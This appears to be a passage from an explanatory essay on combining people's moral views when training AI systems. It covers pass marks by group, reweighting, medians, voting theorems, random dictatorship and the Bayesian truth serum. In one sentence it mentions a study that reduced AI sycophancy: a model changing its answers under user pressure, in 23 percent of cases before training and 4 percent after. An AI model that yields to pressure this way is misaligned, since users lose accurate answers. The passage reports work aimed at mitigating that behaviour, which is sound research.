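A floor is also easy to exploit if it applies to accounts. If the floor is half weight, someone with 200 fake accounts is guaranteed the influence of 100 people at full weight, so the developer should guarantee the floor only to verified individuals. Graded weights suit decisions that add up many views. A draft board decides whether to excuse one man, so it can't apply a weight of 60 percent, although the British tribunals did something similar when they assigned objectors like Roy Ridgway to non-combatant duties.

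### A different cutoff for each group

If the test underestimates sincere people in group B, the firm could lower that group's pass mark. Suppose that scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that pretenders in both groups score alike. A mark low enough to pass 90 percent of the sincere people in group B would also pass 47 percent of the group's pretenders. Among the group's 1,000 members, 180 more sincere people and 27 more pretenders would pass. The change would be worthwhile, and a pass would still mean nearly the same thing in both groups, since 95 percent of those who passed in group B would be sincere, compared with 98 percent in group A.

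One objection is that two people with identical scores get different verdicts. A defender can reply that the same score can be different evidence depending on the speaker. For example, a long pause may suggest invention in most speakers but mean little in an autistic speaker. That is a good reason to calibrate how pauses are interpreted, but it does not justify lowering the standard for everything else the speaker says.

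Since 1991, American law has barred employers from using different cutoffs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban does not cover disability, for which employers generally have to make reasonable accommodations, so extra time for an autistic applicant is much easier to defend than a lower pass mark for a religious minority. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) assumes for legal reasons that designers may use group membership while building a classifier but not while judging a person. A survey team could likewise use group membership to find questions that work equally well across groups, then ask everyone those questions.

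People may also lie about which group they belong to. If all 900 pretenders in group A claimed to be in group B, about 240 more of them would pass, more than the 180 sincere people the lower cutoff was meant to help.

This is a realistic worry for online studies. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) found across four studies that a substantial number of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk misrepresented themselves to qualify for a study. They warn that impostors can make up a large share of responses when researchers recruit from rare populations. For example, if 2 percent of workers are autistic and 5 percent of the rest falsely claim to be, 71 percent of the workers who say they are autistic would be impostors.

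Asking for proof would exclude people without a diagnosis. Keeping the cutoffs secret would remove the reason to lie, but *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) models people who don't know their group's cutoff as preparing for a common one. Some sincere members of group B might then prepare more than they need to, or not apply. Offering everybody the easier format is usually simpler, because nobody then gains by claiming a different identity.

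### Reweighting the people who remain

The firm could keep its filter and give the remaining members of group B enough extra weight to restore the group's 10 percent share. This works if the people the filter removed had the same mix of views as those it kept.

Suppose instead that 40 percent of each group thinks eating meat is wrong. The filter leaves that share unchanged in group A, but in group B it removes 250 of the 400 people who hold this view and only 100 of the 600 who don't, so the share there falls to 23 percent. Across both groups, the share falls from 40 to 38.6 percent. Reweighting restores group B's full influence but lowers the overall share further, to 38.3 percent, because that influence now belongs to the group's remaining members, who mostly disagree with those who were removed.

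Reweighting by viewpoint instead would require knowing how many sincere people hold each view, which is what the filter was supposed to establish. A better correction uses the audit's re-interviews. If the team re-interviews a random 35 of the 350 people removed from group B, it can put those who seem sincere back into the data and count each one ten times. The result will be noisy and will inherit any bias in the interviews, but it will represent the people the filter removed.

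### Taking the median

Testers would have less need to detect lies if people gained nothing by lying. Averaging answers gives people a reason to exaggerate, as in the earlier survey about killing animals for food. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 on the same scale from 0 to 10. The person who answered 7 could raise the average from 3.4 to 4.0 by answering 10 instead.

The median, or middle answer, is 3, and it stays at 3 if she says 10. She could move it only by answering below 3, which would push it further from her own view. The person at 2 could move it only by answering above 3, which would also make the result worse for him.

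The median is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by lying, if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when everyone has an ideal point on the scale and likes results less the further they move from it in either direction. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that if a strategyproof rule treats everyone alike and depends only on their ideal points, it has to be a median, possibly with some fixed extra votes added in advance. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that these rules also resist groups who coordinate their lies.

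But outliers have very little influence on the median, even when everybody believes they are sincere. If 90 people answer 2 and 10 people answer 9, the median is 2, the same as if a filter had removed the ten.

The extra votes can help. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) considers 100 voters who want a whole budget spent on one project and 99 who want it all spent on another. The median gives everything to the first project. If the organisers add fixed "phantom" votes, evenly spaced along the scale and numbering one more than the voters, the median gives each project money in proportion to its support. Freeman and colleagues proved that, with two projects, this is the only strategyproof rule of its kind that does so.

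The fix works fully only when people hold opposite extremes. If 90 people answer 0 and 10 answer 10, the phantom votes raise the result from 0 to 1, the same as the average. But if 90 people answer 2 and 10 answer 9, the result stays at 2, while the average is 2.7.

### Views that don't fit on one scale

Many moral disagreements involve more than one issue. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order, every voting rule that doesn't use chance either always lets the same voter decide or sometimes rewards voters for lying about their preferences.

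For example, suppose 100 annotators choose among three replies to the request for a lamb recipe. Forty want the plain recipe, 35 want a recipe with a short note about animal welfare, and 25 want a refusal but would settle for the note. If the reply with the most votes wins, honest voting produces the plain recipe. The 25 do better by claiming the note is their first choice. They are lying about their ranking but sincerely care about animals, so a test of whether they care would not detect the lie.

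Standard training methods for AI systems have a similar weakness. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, under idealised conditions, these methods rank replies by how often a random annotator would prefer each one to a random alternative. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that tends to favour compromises over options that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators who understand the rule can gain by misreporting their preferences, for instance by marking down their favourite reply's closest rival.

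Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods that estimate each annotator's values and then choose the behaviour that best serves the group. In the worst case, a single annotator who exaggerates can make the resulting system almost useless to everyone else. But they proved that with k annotators, a fully strategyproof method, under which nobody gains by lying, may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit. They propose a compromise that takes the median of the annotators' estimated values on each feature of a reply. It leaves only a small incentive to lie if there is enough data and the system can adjust each feature separately. As with any median, outliers would still have little influence.

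A developer can also get around the theorem by picking an annotator at random for each question and following her choice, a method called random dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying, because an annotator's answer matters only when it decides the outcome. If 10 percent of annotators object to lamb recipes, the objection appears in about 10 percent of replies, whereas under majority voting it would almost never appear.

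Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a developer can replace the lottery with a single system that varies its replies. This system can give every annotator the same expected benefit as the lottery would, exactly or as nearly as the developer likes. In tests on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the Community Alignment project's AI replies, it lost only a limited part of the best possible total benefit. The proofs assume that a fixed list of features captures what people value.

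In theory, there is no limit to how badly random dictatorship can do. It does worst when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way, a situation moral outliers will recognise. The method doesn't count intensity, because people could exaggerate it, so it gives no extra weight to people who really do care more.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a guarantee that no annotator ends up worse off than if the system had chosen at random. On the Community Alignment data, some annotators fell below that level under the other methods, including random dictatorship. The guarantee gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below that level, which leaves annotators somewhat worse off on average. But the weight depends on the preferences people report, so it could give them a reason to exaggerate again.

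Their proof that random dictatorship is strategyproof applies only if the developer fixes everyone's weight before seeing any answers. Reliability weights like those of Huang and colleagues break this condition. An annotator who knows that agreement raises her weight could hide her unusual views on minor questions to keep more influence over the questions she cares about most.

Weighting people's answers by accuracy can reward honesty if someone later checks the answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) presents such a system for questions like whether a road is congested, which road sensors eventually settle. Sensors can't settle moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to kill insects.

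### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. Accurate predictions earn points, and so does an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

points for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

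Suppose 10 percent of people say that killing insects is wrong. They predict that 20 percent will say so, and everyone else predicts 4 percent. The average prediction, taken as a geometric mean, is 4.7 percent, so the objectors gain ln(10/4.7), or about 0.76 points, while the others lose about 0.05.

The others expect to lose points if they pretend to object, even though this seems to reward pretending. They don't know the true share of objectors. They think it is about 4 percent, and they expect the few objectors to predict more than that. The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think.

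Some evidence suggests that truth-serum scoring works. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, from lists in which a third of the items were made up. Paying people by their truth-serum scores reduced false claims of recognition. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the scores to train an AI model not to change its answers under pressure from users, and the share it changed fell from 23 to 4 percent. But the "respondents" in that study were many answers from one model, which are much more alike than answers from people with opposing moral views would be.

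*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the assumptions behind Prelec's proof. The group must be large. People must start with the same expectations about how common each view is, and those who give the same answer must draw the same conclusions from it. Once the true share of people holding each view is known, one person's answer must reveal nothing more about another's.

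Most of these assumptions hold less well for very small minorities. Suppose one person in a survey of 1,000 objects to killing insects, and the average prediction is 1 percent, perhaps because the form accepts only whole numbers. She gets ln(0.1/1), or −2.3 points, for telling the truth. If one other respondent shared her view, she would get −1.6, so her score depends heavily on who else is in the sample. The formula would not work at all with predictions of zero. Later versions of the scheme work with few respondents, but a small survey will usually include nobody who holds a view this rare.

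A person who has argued about insects for years may also know that almost nobody agrees with her, while people who have never thought about it may overestimate how many do. She would then expect to lose points by being honest. Two people can object for different reasons, one because of a Jain upbringing and the other after studying insect nervous systems. They may then have very different estimates of how many others agree.

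The scheme also depends on how people value the payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) notes that schemes of this type usually assume each extra point is worth the same to everyone, which fails if, say, a company pays a bonus only above a certain score. The scheme is therefore better suited to annotators who click carelessly for money than to a campaigner who would gladly give up a few dollars to change how an AI system treats millions of users.
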